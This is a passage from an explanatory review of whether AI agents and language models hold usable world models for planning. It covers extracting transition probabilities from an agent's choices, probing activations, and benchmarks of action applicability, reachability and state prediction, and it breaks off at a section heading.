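This is greater than 1 exactly when $p$ is greater than $(r+1)/(n+1)$, so we can tell from each choice by an optimal agent whether $p$ is above or below that threshold. With ten tries, the robot prefers seven successes to six because 0.7 is above 7/11, or 0.636. It prefers seven to eight because 0.7 is below 8/11, or 0.727. The estimate of $p$ is the midpoint of these two thresholds, 0.682.

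If the agent is imperfect, each choice is less informative. With a permitted failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1, the same choices show only that $p$ is between 0.612 and 0.748. The algorithm combines the limits from all the choices and checks whether the true probability lies between them. If it does, the transition receives a certificate, and the error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

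The first term is slightly more than half the distance between neighbouring marks, and it shrinks as $1/n$. The second term is of order $\delta$ and doesn't shrink with more repetitions. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$ it is 0.031. The bound by Richens and colleagues shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it approaches zero, so in this example it becomes the tighter bound after about 250 repetitions.

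Lu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in another world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from 4,000 random steps and planned with its own estimated probabilities. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the researchers report an upper bound of 0.67% on the error and compare it with 5.31% for the older bound. But 5.31% is the amount by which the older bound exceeds the measured error, and the matching figure for the new bound is 0.35%. The older bound is about 5.6%. Comparing that with 0.67% is still slightly unfair, because the older formula counts steps and the new one counts repetitions, which take two steps each. For 100 repetitions, the older bound is about 4.0%, so the new one is roughly six times as tight.

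The drawback is that only 7.3% of the tested transitions received a certificate at these settings, and 29.2% did with $\delta = 0.1$. The choices are hard because neighbouring counts are almost equally likely. If a lift works 70% of the time, exactly 71 successes in 100 tries are 98.6% as likely as exactly 70, and an agent with a permitted failure rate of 1% must distinguish between them. These agents had seen each state–action pair only about 40 times on average.

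The paper's appendix also has results for an Atari-based world with 100 states, but they don't fit the theorem. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound can't exceed 0.8% for any $p$, but Lu and colleagues report a mean error of 5.3% and a gap of 9.8 percentage points between bound and error. Either these figures measure something else or they contain a mistake.

Lu and colleagues had an agent explore a maze of 625 cells for 30,000 random steps and then plan routes with what it had learned. They placed a key and a door where the transitions had certificates, and a pen and paper where the transitions had none. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it kept walking into walls and often got stuck in loops.

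This shows that plans tend to work where the model is right, as one would expect. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs the certificates to find those regions. The agent had about ten observations per state–action pair on average, probably spread very unevenly, and simply counting its visits might have picked out much the same regions. Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison with visit counts.

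A planner needs actions that have a certificate and are also affordances, but some actions meet only one of these conditions. A lift that works 30% of the time can have a certificate if the agent knows that it usually fails, but it isn't an affordance at any reasonable tolerance. A lift that works 99% of the time is an affordance even if the agent wrongly avoids it.

### The test needs an answer key

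Certification requires knowing the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. This seems to defeat the purpose, since someone who knows the probability doesn't need to extract it from an agent. The requirement also explains part of the extracted estimate's accuracy. That estimate always lies between the limits, and a transition passes only if the true probability does too, so the two can't be far apart.

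An engineer can therefore use the method to check which parts of the agent's knowledge are reliable, provided that a simulator or a log of past attempts supplies the true probabilities. Lu and colleagues hope to develop criteria that need only the agent's behaviour, but haven't done so yet.

Their third theorem shows why that will be hard. Suppose an agent falls short of the best achievable success by more than a fraction $\gamma$ on every goal in some set. An observer who doesn't know this might look for a world model in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal, with a shortfall of at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is smaller than $\gamma$. Any such model must be wrong about some action. If $P_{max}$ is the best achievable chance of success on one of the goals, the error in the next-state distribution, measured in total variation distance, is more than

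$$\frac{(\gamma - \delta)\,P_{max}}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $P_{max} = 0.9$ and a depth of 10, that is about 0.019. The actual error can be far larger. A robot that avoids a perfectly good lift looks sensible in a world where the lift is broken, and nothing in its behaviour shows which world it is in. (The theorem also states that one can always construct such a model, but the proof assumes that one exists.)

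An evaluator can detect some bad readings without knowing the true probability. If an agent prefers seven successes to six but also prefers four to five, no single probability explains both choices, at least for small $\delta$. Consistent choices are necessary for an accurate reading but not sufficient, since they can all fit the same wrong probability.

### Looking inside instead

Researchers with access to a network's activations can train a *probe*, a small function that reads some feature of the world from those activations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites the Othello network as evidence of representations of such features, but cautions that ordinary language pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions, which planning depends on.

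Richens and colleagues compare probes with the choice test. A probe usually needs labelled examples, so someone has to decide in advance what the states are, and a new agent or environment may require a new probe. It can also be unclear whether the knowledge was already in the network or the probe learned it during its own training. The choice test avoids these problems because it has no trained parts, although the tester still has to name the states and outcomes in the goals.

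But the choice test can miss what a poor planner knows, which a probe might find.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it can miss | Can it show use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice test | Control over goals, and the first move | Transition probabilities | Knowledge the agent can't turn into good choices | No |
| Probe | Activations, usually with labelled states | Usually the present state | What actions do, and features in a form too complex for the probe | No |
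| Altering activations | A known representation and a way to change it | Whether behaviour depends on it | Other copies of the same information | Yes, for the altered feature |

To show that an agent uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the agent's behavior changes. If they alter the part of a robot's activations that encodes the green block's position, and the robot then reaches for the new position, it was using that information. This shows only that the robot uses a state description. To show that it uses a predictor, they would have to change what it expects an action to do and find that its plans change to match.

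Richens and colleagues worry that arguments of this type are circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. That would be a problem if researchers assumed that the agent responds sensibly, but an experiment tests whether it does. Because the robot could ignore the change or behave erratically, passing the test is evidence that it has a causal model.

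### Putting the bets to a language model

No study published by late 2026 seems to have run either recovery algorithm on a language model. In their tabletop experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues prompt the model directly for possible moves and next states rather than trying to recover probabilities from its choices. The form such a test would take is fairly clear, though.

The prompt would describe the table, the gripper and the slippery block, state the ten-lift bet in a sentence or two, and ask the model to answer "left" or "right". The tester then varies the limit and looks for the point at which the model's answer changes.

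The prompt shouldn't give the success rate, so the model has to infer it. If the prompt includes a record of 40 earlier lifts, the test measures how well the model learns from the record. If it includes only a description of the gripper, the test measures what the model expects from pre-training, but grippers in general have no true success rate to compare with the answer. Using a simulated gripper and describing it in detail would solve this, since the tester could measure its success rate separately.

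Arithmetic errors are the most obvious confound, especially for a language model that answers immediately. The tester can check for them by offering the same bets with the success rate stated in the prompt. If the model switches bets at the right point when told the rate is 70%, its switches when the rate isn't stated probably reflect its beliefs. Bets on short runs are easier to state and calculate.

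With a written prompt, the tester can avoid most of the arithmetic. The theorem's tasks repeat an action many times because they have to create known probabilities from the agent's own world, whereas a prompt can state a probability directly. For instance, the model could choose between betting that the next lift succeeds and betting that a ball drawn from an urn is red, when 60 of the 100 balls are red. The tester changes the number of red balls until the model switches bets, and the percentage of red balls at that point approximates the probability of success that the model assigns to the lift. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, because the urn isn't part of the world in which the agent is competent. The tester has to assume that the model tries to win, but can check this with bets whose probabilities are stated.

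A second confound is wording. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that weaker models' decision thresholds differed systematically between supposedly equivalent versions of the same problem, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. A careful tester would still use several phrasings, such as "at least four lifts fail" instead of "at most six succeed", swap left and right, and report how much the estimate varies.

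The share of votes for an answer is a poor measure of a model's confidence. If a tester asks the same question 100 times, 70 votes for "left" don't reliably show mild confidence. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that when researchers asked language models to give an answer with a set probability, the responses were close to a step function, with nearly all answers on one side or the other. All but one of the models also favoured "1" over "0". A tester can still use a step to find the point where a model switches its choice, but a preference for one label can move that point, which is another reason to exchange the labels.

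Reading the model's probabilities for each answer directly doesn't remove the noise. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that these probabilities varied between runs of the same prompt, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. It also found that the probabilities the model stated for its own choices differed from those implied by its actual choices, so asking a model what it would choose can't replace observing its choices.

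In two related experiments, language models' choices were orderly enough to suggest that the test is feasible, though neither experiment recovered the effects of actions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted simple behavioural models to language models' choices between options with different attributes, and the fitted models predicted new choices well. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for both probabilities and decisions in simplified clinical diagnosis tasks. They tested whether a nearly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. The stated probabilities imperfectly summarised what the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

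A small world would need a manageable number of calls. Ten limits, five wordings, two label orders and 20 repeats come to 2,000 short calls for one transition, or 60,000 for the 30 moves that work on the three-block table. The tester should also include moves that don't work. If another block sits on top of the slippery one and the gripper can't lift both, the estimate should drop to nearly zero. A model that places the same bets on a free block and a covered one doesn't distinguish an affordance from an impossible move, even if its estimate for the free block is reasonable.

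## Whether language models know which actions are possible

A language model that has read thousands of descriptions of people stacking blocks will know that a gripper can lift a block. To plan, it also needs to know whether the gripper can lift a particular block now. The gripper can't lift the red block, for example, if another block is on top of it. To answer correctly, the model has to know this rule, know how the blocks are currently arranged, and give its answer in the form the question requires. A wrong answer can come from failing at any of the three, and test scores alone rarely show which.

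### What objects are good for

General knowledge about objects is easier to test. *Text2Afford* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,368 pairs, each made up of a sentence and an object it mentions. People judged which of 15 kinds of use each object affords. The language models of the time did poorly on uncommon uses, and models trained on images as well as text weren't reliably better. Fine-tuning on a few examples improved both kinds of model.

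Losing track of the state can't explain these failures, because a single sentence describes only one situation. Missing knowledge probably explains many of them, because people seldom write about unusual uses of ordinary things. But some of the improvement from fine-tuning may only reflect practice with the format. The models are also long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

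Even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for planning, because whether an action is possible also depends on the object's current state. A person can usually sit on a chair, but not while it is upside down on a table.

### One state, one action

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about particular states. Its questions come from 13 planning domains written in PDDL, a formal language that, like STRIPS, lists each action's preconditions and effects. Planning software worked out the correct answers, and templates turned the formal descriptions into English. The *applicability* questions ask whether an agent can carry out an action in the state described. Because these worlds are deterministic, applicable actions can count as affordances.

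In one item, eight people each have one object, and the only possible action is for two of them to swap. Zoe has a guitar, Dave ice skates, Vic a whale, Heidi a necklace, Carol a frisbee and Alice a zebra. The yes/no question is whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates. She can, because each of them has the object named. The multiple-choice question offers four swaps:

- Carol's frisbee for Alice's zebra
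- Zoe's guitar for Vic's necklace
- Heidi's guitar for Zoe's zebra
- Vic's guitar for Zoe's zebra

Only the first swap is possible. Vic doesn't have the necklace, and in the last two swaps neither person has the object named. Knowing what guitars are for doesn't help. The prompt states who has what, so the model only has to check each swap against that list and doesn't have to remember a sequence of events.

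GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answered 97% of the yes/no applicability questions correctly and 89% of the multiple-choice ones.

### Listing every possible action

A planner usually has no shortlist of candidate actions to choose from. So in *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) asked models to list all the applicable actions, and counted an answer as correct only if the list was exactly right. In the swap example, any two people can trade, so the full list contains 28 of the 1,568 swaps that one could name.

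| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 89% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 87% | 14% |
| o1-preview | 93% | 95% | 44% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | about 0% |

The drop is partly due to scoring. A model that remembered each possible swap 97% of the time, and never invented one, would produce all 28 only 43% of the time. But most of the benchmark's states have fewer than ten applicable actions, and with nine the same model would succeed 76% of the time. For its score to fall to 25%, it would have to remember each action only about 86% of the time. So GPT-4o seems to have been worse at finding possible actions than at checking them. (The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 prompts also included examples of step-by-step reasoning.)

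Kokel and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for incomplete lists that contained no invented actions. This raised the score of o1-preview from 44% to 57% and that of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, from 10% to 38%. Mixtral had evidently left out many actions. An omission can leave a planner unable to solve a task, while an invented action can lead to a plan that fails when the robot tries it.

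One could instead ask a yes/no question about every candidate action. This takes nine questions per state on the three-block table but 1,568 in the swap example. A model that is right 97% of the time on both possible and impossible swaps would approve 27 of the 28 possible ones, but also about 46 impossible ones. High accuracy on a balanced set of yes/no questions is therefore not enough when most actions are impossible.

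Some of the errors on full lists come from unclear rules. The English description of a ferry domain says that the ferry carries one car at a time and can sail between any two locations, but readers must infer that it can only leave from the port where it is. When Kokel and colleagues added the formal definitions to the English descriptions, the share of full lists that DeepSeek V3 got right rose from 21% to 32%. But 68% were still wrong with every rule in the prompt, so missing rules were a minor cause.

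Training can also help. Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned Granite 8B, a small model, on questions from eight of the domains and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy on applicability rose from 50% to 74% on yes/no questions and from 14% to 62% on multiple choice. The model evidently learned something about checking preconditions that carried over to new domains. But 14% is well below chance, which suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the required form. The multiple-choice gain therefore overstates how much the model learned about actions.

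### Whether reasoning removes the errors

The scores for reasoning models in *ACPBench Hard* are hard to interpret because Kokel and colleagues limited most outputs to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). In the 2024 study, o1-preview used an average of 5,705 tokens per multiple-choice question. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning, got only 5% of the full lists of possible actions right and may often have run out of tokens. GPT OSS 120B had a limit of 4,000 tokens and got none right. But it correctly described the effects of actions 79% of the time, so it probably knows more about preconditions than its score of zero suggests.

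*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this problem by allowing Qwen3.5-27B up to 32,768 tokens in its first response. The model listed the applicable actions correctly 39% of the time, and 47% with notes from a memory system added. These are the newest scores on the benchmark, but the model has only 27 billion parameters and is small enough to run on four consumer graphics cards. A model that size still makes errors when it has room to reason, but we can't tell from these scores how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

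Huang and colleagues also had the model write a program that encoded the problem and searched its states. Accuracy on the full lists fell to 28%. But across all eight tasks in the benchmark, the final answer was correct in all 325 cases where the program enumerated the states correctly. Most failures on two of the harder tasks came from programs that got the rules or the search wrong, so a model can mistranslate a description even when a computer does the searching.

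Huang and colleagues tested whether models know more than they express by training linear probes on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, and the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the researchers interpret as knowledge that the model failed to put into its answer. They may be right, but as with any probe, the probe may have learned some of that knowledge in its own training. The averages include models as small as 0.8 billion parameters.

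### Actions that never become possible

An action that is impossible now may be possible later. If the ferry is at port 0, it can't sail from port 1 to port 0, but it can do so after sailing to port 1. In the two benchmarks, *reachability* questions ask whether a fact can ever become true, starting from the present state, and *action reachability* questions ask whether an action can ever become applicable. A planner can use the answers to abandon branches early if they can't lead to the goal.

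In *ACPBench Hard*, the model has to name an action that will never be applicable, or answer "None" if there isn't one. On the three-block table, the robot can reach every arrangement, and every ordinary move is possible in at least one of them, so the only actions that are never applicable would be nonsensical ones, like putting the red block on itself.

No model that Kokel and colleagues tested scored above 13% on action reachability. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None" and four involved placing a block on itself or removing it from itself, which is impossible. In 2026, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 57% of the questions about facts but only 7% of those about actions.

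One reason is that a single example can prove an action possible, whereas proving it impossible means ruling out every route. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting the results of a complete search into the prompt. Accuracy on facts rose from 57% to 70%, so the search had been part of the difficulty, but accuracy on actions rose only from 7% to 10%. The model still had to work out each action's preconditions and whether they could all hold at once, and it seems to have failed mainly there or in choosing which action to name. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read the results of a search but can't produce them. However, because accuracy on actions stayed so low, the model seems to have had serious trouble reading the results too.

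Question format also matters a great deal here. Across the models and settings tested, average accuracy on action reachability was about 63% for yes/no questions and 3% when the model had to name an action. Guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions, so the underlying gap is smaller than it looks.

Huang and colleagues argue from a statistical analysis of all eight tasks that planning draws on two separate abilities, checking individual steps and working out what is reachable. Models got better at checking steps with size and with reasoning, but neither helped them work out what is reachable. However, the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and nearly all the models failed nearly all the questions on action reachability. The lack of improvement may only mean that these questions were too hard for every model in the study.

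Evidence from stronger models supports that reading. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on *Petri nets*, in which tokens sit in places and a *transition* moves them. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens, so it works like an action with preconditions. One kind of question is whether a given transition can ever fire. Others include how many states are reachable within a set number of steps. The prompt contains all the rules and the full starting state.

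| Reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol | Easy nets | Hard nets |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 82.7% | 31.3% |
| High | 92.9% | 59.8% |
| Extra high | 96.4% | 77.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so on hard nets the model did barely better than chance at medium effort, but it answered most questions correctly at the highest setting. The rules, states and question format were the same at every effort setting, so the improvement came from more reasoning. Writing the nets in a more explicit notation raised the average score of four models by only about six percentage points.

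These scores average several kinds of question, so they don't measure action reachability alone. But they show that a failure at one level of reasoning effort is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. That much reasoning may still take too much compute to repeat at every state in a planner's search.

### Judging a chess position by its legal moves

In all the questions so far, the prompt describes the current situation. But a model that sees only the list of moves in a chess game has to work out where the pieces are. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues tested this in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) by asking a model to write down the position after a series of moves, then comparing the legal moves in that position with those in the true one.

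Counting the correct squares would be simpler, but it can mislead. A board that is correct except for a missing king matches on 63 of 64 squares, or 98%, yet it isn't a legal chess position. Harang and colleagues instead generate random sequences of $m$ moves that are legal from the model's version, $\tilde{S}$, and measure how many are also legal from the true position, $S$:

$$p_m(S,\tilde{S}) = \Pr\big(\text{a random } m\text{-move sequence from } \tilde{S} \text{ is legal from } S\big)$$

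They also define a reverse measure, which starts from the true position and so detects legal moves that the model's version of the position wrongly excludes. The comparison uses legal moves the way a planner uses an affordance set.

The researchers took 10,000 games from the website Lichess, split them into five groups of 2,000, and cut the games in each group to a different length between five and 50 moves. They gave GPT-4o the moves and asked for the position in FEN, the standard notation for a chessboard. With $m = 4$, the average score was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves.

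If each of the four moves is equally likely to be legal, a score of 0.6 means each move is legal about 88% of the time, and a score of 0.015 means about 35%. Harang and colleagues also state that the chance of a legal next move stayed near one. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.015, because the other three moves would then each be legal only about a quarter of the time.

A chess program worked out the legal moves from GPT-4o's position, so the test didn't measure whether the model could do this itself. The decline with length suggests that the model lost track of the pieces. The notation may also have caused some failures. For example, FEN uses one letter to record whose turn it is, and a mistake in that letter makes every move illegal even if all the pieces are in the right place.

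Harang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording the prompt, or asking the model to reason step by step, could change the results substantially. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. A model that reconstructed the board after every move might do much better, so the experiment gives little indication of how current reasoning models would perform.

### Do illegal moves rule out a world model?

In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion stated in the title from similar failures. Kreinin played deliberately weak chess moves against a language model to avoid openings it had seen many times. It replied sensibly until about move 10, then tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When Kreinin repeated the experiment in 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

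Kreinin argues that knowing where the pieces are would help a language model very little in predicting text about chess, so a model can read an enormous number of games without learning that legal moves depend on the position. If language models fail to learn something so basic, Kreinin argues, we shouldn't expect text prediction to give them a model of the world in general. Kreinin accepts that machine learning can produce a good model of chess and that language models learn some facts about the world, but thinks language models learn these facts by accident and that nobody can rely on this happening.

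Knowing the position should help considerably in predicting the next chess move, because outside familiar openings it rules out most of the moves a player might write down. The premise about prediction is therefore doubtful. The Othello network also learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. A better version of the argument is that chess makes up a tiny part of a general model's training text, so tracking the board well would improve the model's overall predictions very little.

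Performance varies too much between models for a general conclusion. Users who tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, on chess reported about five illegal moves in 8,205. An error rate that low would be hard to achieve without using the board position in some way, since most games soon leave the known openings.

At the other extreme, *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Claude wrote about a chess benchmark of the same name, reports that 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal. When the prompt listed the legal moves, the share rose to 73%. The summary attributes the difference to an inadequate internal model of the board. But a model given the list doesn't have to track the position or apply the rules, so the experiment can't distinguish trouble with one from trouble with the other.

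The failures in the remaining 27% must have a cause other than ignorance of chess, because the model only had to copy an entry from the list in the prompt. The cause could be the answer format or a failure to follow instructions, and it may also explain some of the illegal moves made without the list. The evidence for such a low success rate is also weak, because it comes from a second-hand summary.

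A better experiment would add a third condition, in which the model sees the current position but not the legal moves. If it stopped making illegal moves there, it had been losing track of the pieces; if it stopped only when given the list of legal moves, it had trouble applying the rules. According to the summary, competent human players almost never make illegal moves. But they normally play with a board in front of them, so a fairer comparison would be with people playing blindfold.

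*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a more systematic version of Kreinin's tactic. The researchers trained models on sequences of chess moves, then searched for legal sequences that would lead each model to predict an illegal move. They found such sequences for every model, though the training method and data made a significant difference. The board positions they could read from the activations had only a limited causal connection with the models' predictions. These results are good evidence that the models' knowledge of chess was incomplete, but they don't show that the models had none, because a single illegal prediction is enough to fail the test.

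It matters for planning whether a model has forgotten the position or doesn't know the rules, because a planner can largely make up for forgetting by storing the position outside the model and putting it in the prompt at every step. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a program that lets language models play each other, takes this approach, and its creator blames most of the models' bad chess on bad prompting. But the program also enforces legal moves, so the absence of illegal moves in its games doesn't show whether the models know the rules.

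Kreinin expected that particular failures would stop reproducing, and suggested that critics would suspect hidden chess tools or targeted training data. Kreinin also predicted that language models would never handle large code bases autonomously, because that requires a model of the program. This prediction looks wrong, since language-model agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the agents may manage with a less complete model of the program than Kreinin thought necessary, because they can reread the files and run the code instead of remembering everything, much as Brooks recommended for robots.

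## Whether language models predict what actions will do

A planner needs to consider positions that haven't been reached yet, as well as the current one. The current position can be stored outside the language model, but without a simulator the model has to predict the others.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 could predict the effects of actions in 31 short text games about science and everyday tasks. Each game recorded its state as a list of about ten objects and their properties. GPT-4 received a state, an action and usually the rules of the game, and had to write the next state.

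The study separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that follow from them. If the player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on. If there is a cup in the sink, it then fills with water, though the player did nothing to the cup. In the best conditions, GPT-4 predicted 77% of direct changes correctly but only 50% of the changes that followed from them. When it had to predict everything in one step and something did change, it was right at most 60% of the time.

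GPT-4 handled most on/off properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature, or background knowledge, such as the aperture of a camera. It also left out some indirect changes that it predicted correctly when asked about them alone, so not every error came from missing knowledge. On the five games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers averaged 80% and GPT-4 averaged 49%, but the researchers had picked the test cases so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right.

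The models of late 2026 still have trouble predicting an action's indirect effects. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, gave 20 models a record of an interaction with a program and asked what the program would return after one more action. The 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, science and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% right and the next best model 28.1%. On average, the models were right 43% of the time when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5% when it also changed things it didn't name.

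The 5% probably exaggerates the difficulty of indirect changes. Almost all the items in that group are long audits in which the deciding information may lie hundreds of turns back, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. In one audit, the models had to track a hidden number through 49 changes. GPT-6 Astra correctly arrived at 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and then applied all the formulas correctly to the wrong number. As in the chess games, a model can know the rules and still lose track of the state. (The averages also count refusals as failures, and four Claude models refused many items.)

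Recognising the right next state is easier than writing it. *R-WoM* (2025) offered models two possible next screens in computer tasks, the true one and a similar one from the same session. The models chose correctly more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### What fine-tuning adds

*From Word to World* tested models that only received a prompt against a small model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from the same environments. The table gives the percentage of responses that each model predicted word for word.

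| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 35 | 67 | 77 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 13 | 49 | 73 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 9 | 44 | 49 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 46 | 66 | 57 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

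In their survey, Li and colleagues call the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models one of the most consistent findings in the field. But some of the gap here comes from how the program words its replies. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13% on ScienceWorld and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 41%, a difference that can't reflect how much science they know. Three examples show a model how the program phrases its replies, but they are too few to teach it how a laboratory works.

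Scores based on wording can also be too high. *MemWM* (2026) points out that a predicted state can closely resemble the true one and still get a crucial fact or rule wrong. For example, a prediction can differ from the true state by only one word but describe a locked door as open.

Fine-tuning in one set of environments may not help much in others. Saban and colleagues tested 20 models, including two built specifically to simulate text environments. The two ranked 15th and 19th. Saban and colleagues didn't test the models these were built from, so the fine-tuning may have helped somewhat, but it didn't make up for the advantages of larger general-purpose models.

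Further training can improve a model's predictions more for actions that change nothing than for actions that change something. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the 2024 text games to compare ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when an action left the state unchanged and by 8.9 points when it changed the state.

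### How errors grow

If a model is right 59.9% of the time at each step, it gets ten steps in a row right only 0.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues used this calculation in 2024 to argue that GPT-4 was of limited use as a simulator. The calculation assumes that something changes at every step and that errors are independent. It also counts a plan as failed if any detail is wrong, although many details don't affect the plan.

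*From Word to World* tested whole plans instead. An agent acted in an environment simulated by the fine-tuned model, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it acted in the real environment from the start, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal. The average ratio was 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.91 for ScienceWorld, 0.92 for TextWorld and 0.67 for WebShop.

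Requiring exact wording can understate how well a model predicts. In TextWorld, the model matched only 71% of single responses, yet most of its plans worked, so many of the mismatches must have been harmless. Results were worst in WebShop, mainly because the model had to invent search results. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

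The predictions were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one in the training data. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when all 4,000 training records came from GPT-4o, and 0.81 when the same number came from four different agents. Both ratios are noisy because GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 13% of real tasks, but they suggest that a fine-tuned model is partial because it covers what the recorded agents did, which isn't necessarily everything that would work.

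A model may accumulate fewer errors if it doesn't have to build on its own predicted states. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, trained a model to read a whole sequence of actions and list the changes each one causes, in a single pass. Ordinary code then applies the changes, so the model doesn't have to restate facts that stay the same. When predicting ten steps ahead on ScienceWorld, the model scored 12.3% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest baseline that predicted directly from the raw history. When the researchers planted a false fact in the starting state, step-by-step prediction carried it forward, but its influence faded with the new method.

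They also changed the future actions and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Only the new model's predictions did so to a statistically significant degree. This is a serious problem for planning with the baselines. A model that predicts nearly the same future whatever the agent does may score well when most of the world stays as it is, but a planner can't use it to compare actions.

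### Predicting effects or writing rules

A model can also predict an action's preconditions and effects separately, the way a STRIPS rule lists them. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for cooking. Suppose a kitchen has sea salt and boiling water but no pepper. Adding salt to the water is possible and leaves it salted. Adding pepper is impossible because there is none, and adding pasta to cold water is impossible because there is no cold water.

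Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 2,000 cooking plans of about 20 steps each, with preconditions and effects for every step. They fine-tuned two small language models on these plans, one to predict preconditions and the other to predict effects. GPT-4 then compared the predicted preconditions with the current state and, if they held, added the predicted effects to the state and deleted any facts that contradicted them.

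Both small models take only the action as input, not the state. The predicted effect is therefore much like an intent, and the preconditions indicate the states in which the action achieves it. This makes the system a partial model by design, but it also means that an action has the same predicted effect wherever it is possible. For example, the effect model can't predict that a third spoonful of salt will ruin the soup.

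On a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible actions, the system was right 81.5% of the time. GPT-4 wrote the material behind the test answers, so this score partly measures agreement with GPT-4. The human evaluations are more informative but small. People judged 77% of the predicted preconditions, 70% of the predicted effects and 63% of the complete state changes to be reasonable. Each figure comes from 30 examples, so the true rate for state changes could be from about 45% to 80%.

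Xie and colleagues also checked whether a planner could meet the preconditions of actions that weren't in the training plans. For 83.5% of 200 new actions, every precondition matched an effect of some known action, with an average of 9.7 ways to satisfy the preconditions of each action. But they checked each precondition separately and didn't find a sequence of actions that makes all of them true at once, so both figures are probably too high.

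In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a PDDL rule once for each action, and people corrected the rules. A classical planner then used the rules to search for plans, so the language model didn't predict any states during planning.

Experts found 59 errors in the rules for 41 actions across three domains, 53 of them in the household domain. In the rule for picking up an object, GPT-4 left out a condition familiar from the block table, that nothing else is on top of the object, even though it had already defined a way to describe stacked objects. It also left out that an item can't be picked up once the robot has mashed it. GPT-4 fixed all the factual errors after 59 messages of feedback in plain English.

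| Method | Household tasks solved | Logistics tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, and the corrected rules flag its mistakes | 48% | 33% |
| Classical planner uses the corrected rules | 95% | 100% |

These experiments date from May 2023, and current models would do much better without help, but the advantage of written rules doesn't depend on the model. A wrong rule can spoil every plan that uses it, but a person can find it and correct it once, whereas a language model that predicts each state itself can make a new mistake at any step. With correct rules, the planner can also look any number of steps ahead without accumulating errors.

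However, someone has to describe the starting state completely in the terms the rules use, and every action must have a definite result. The rules therefore cannot represent a gripper that drops one block in 20. They also don't predict what happens when an action's preconditions fail, so they too are a partial model.

### Good directions from a bad map

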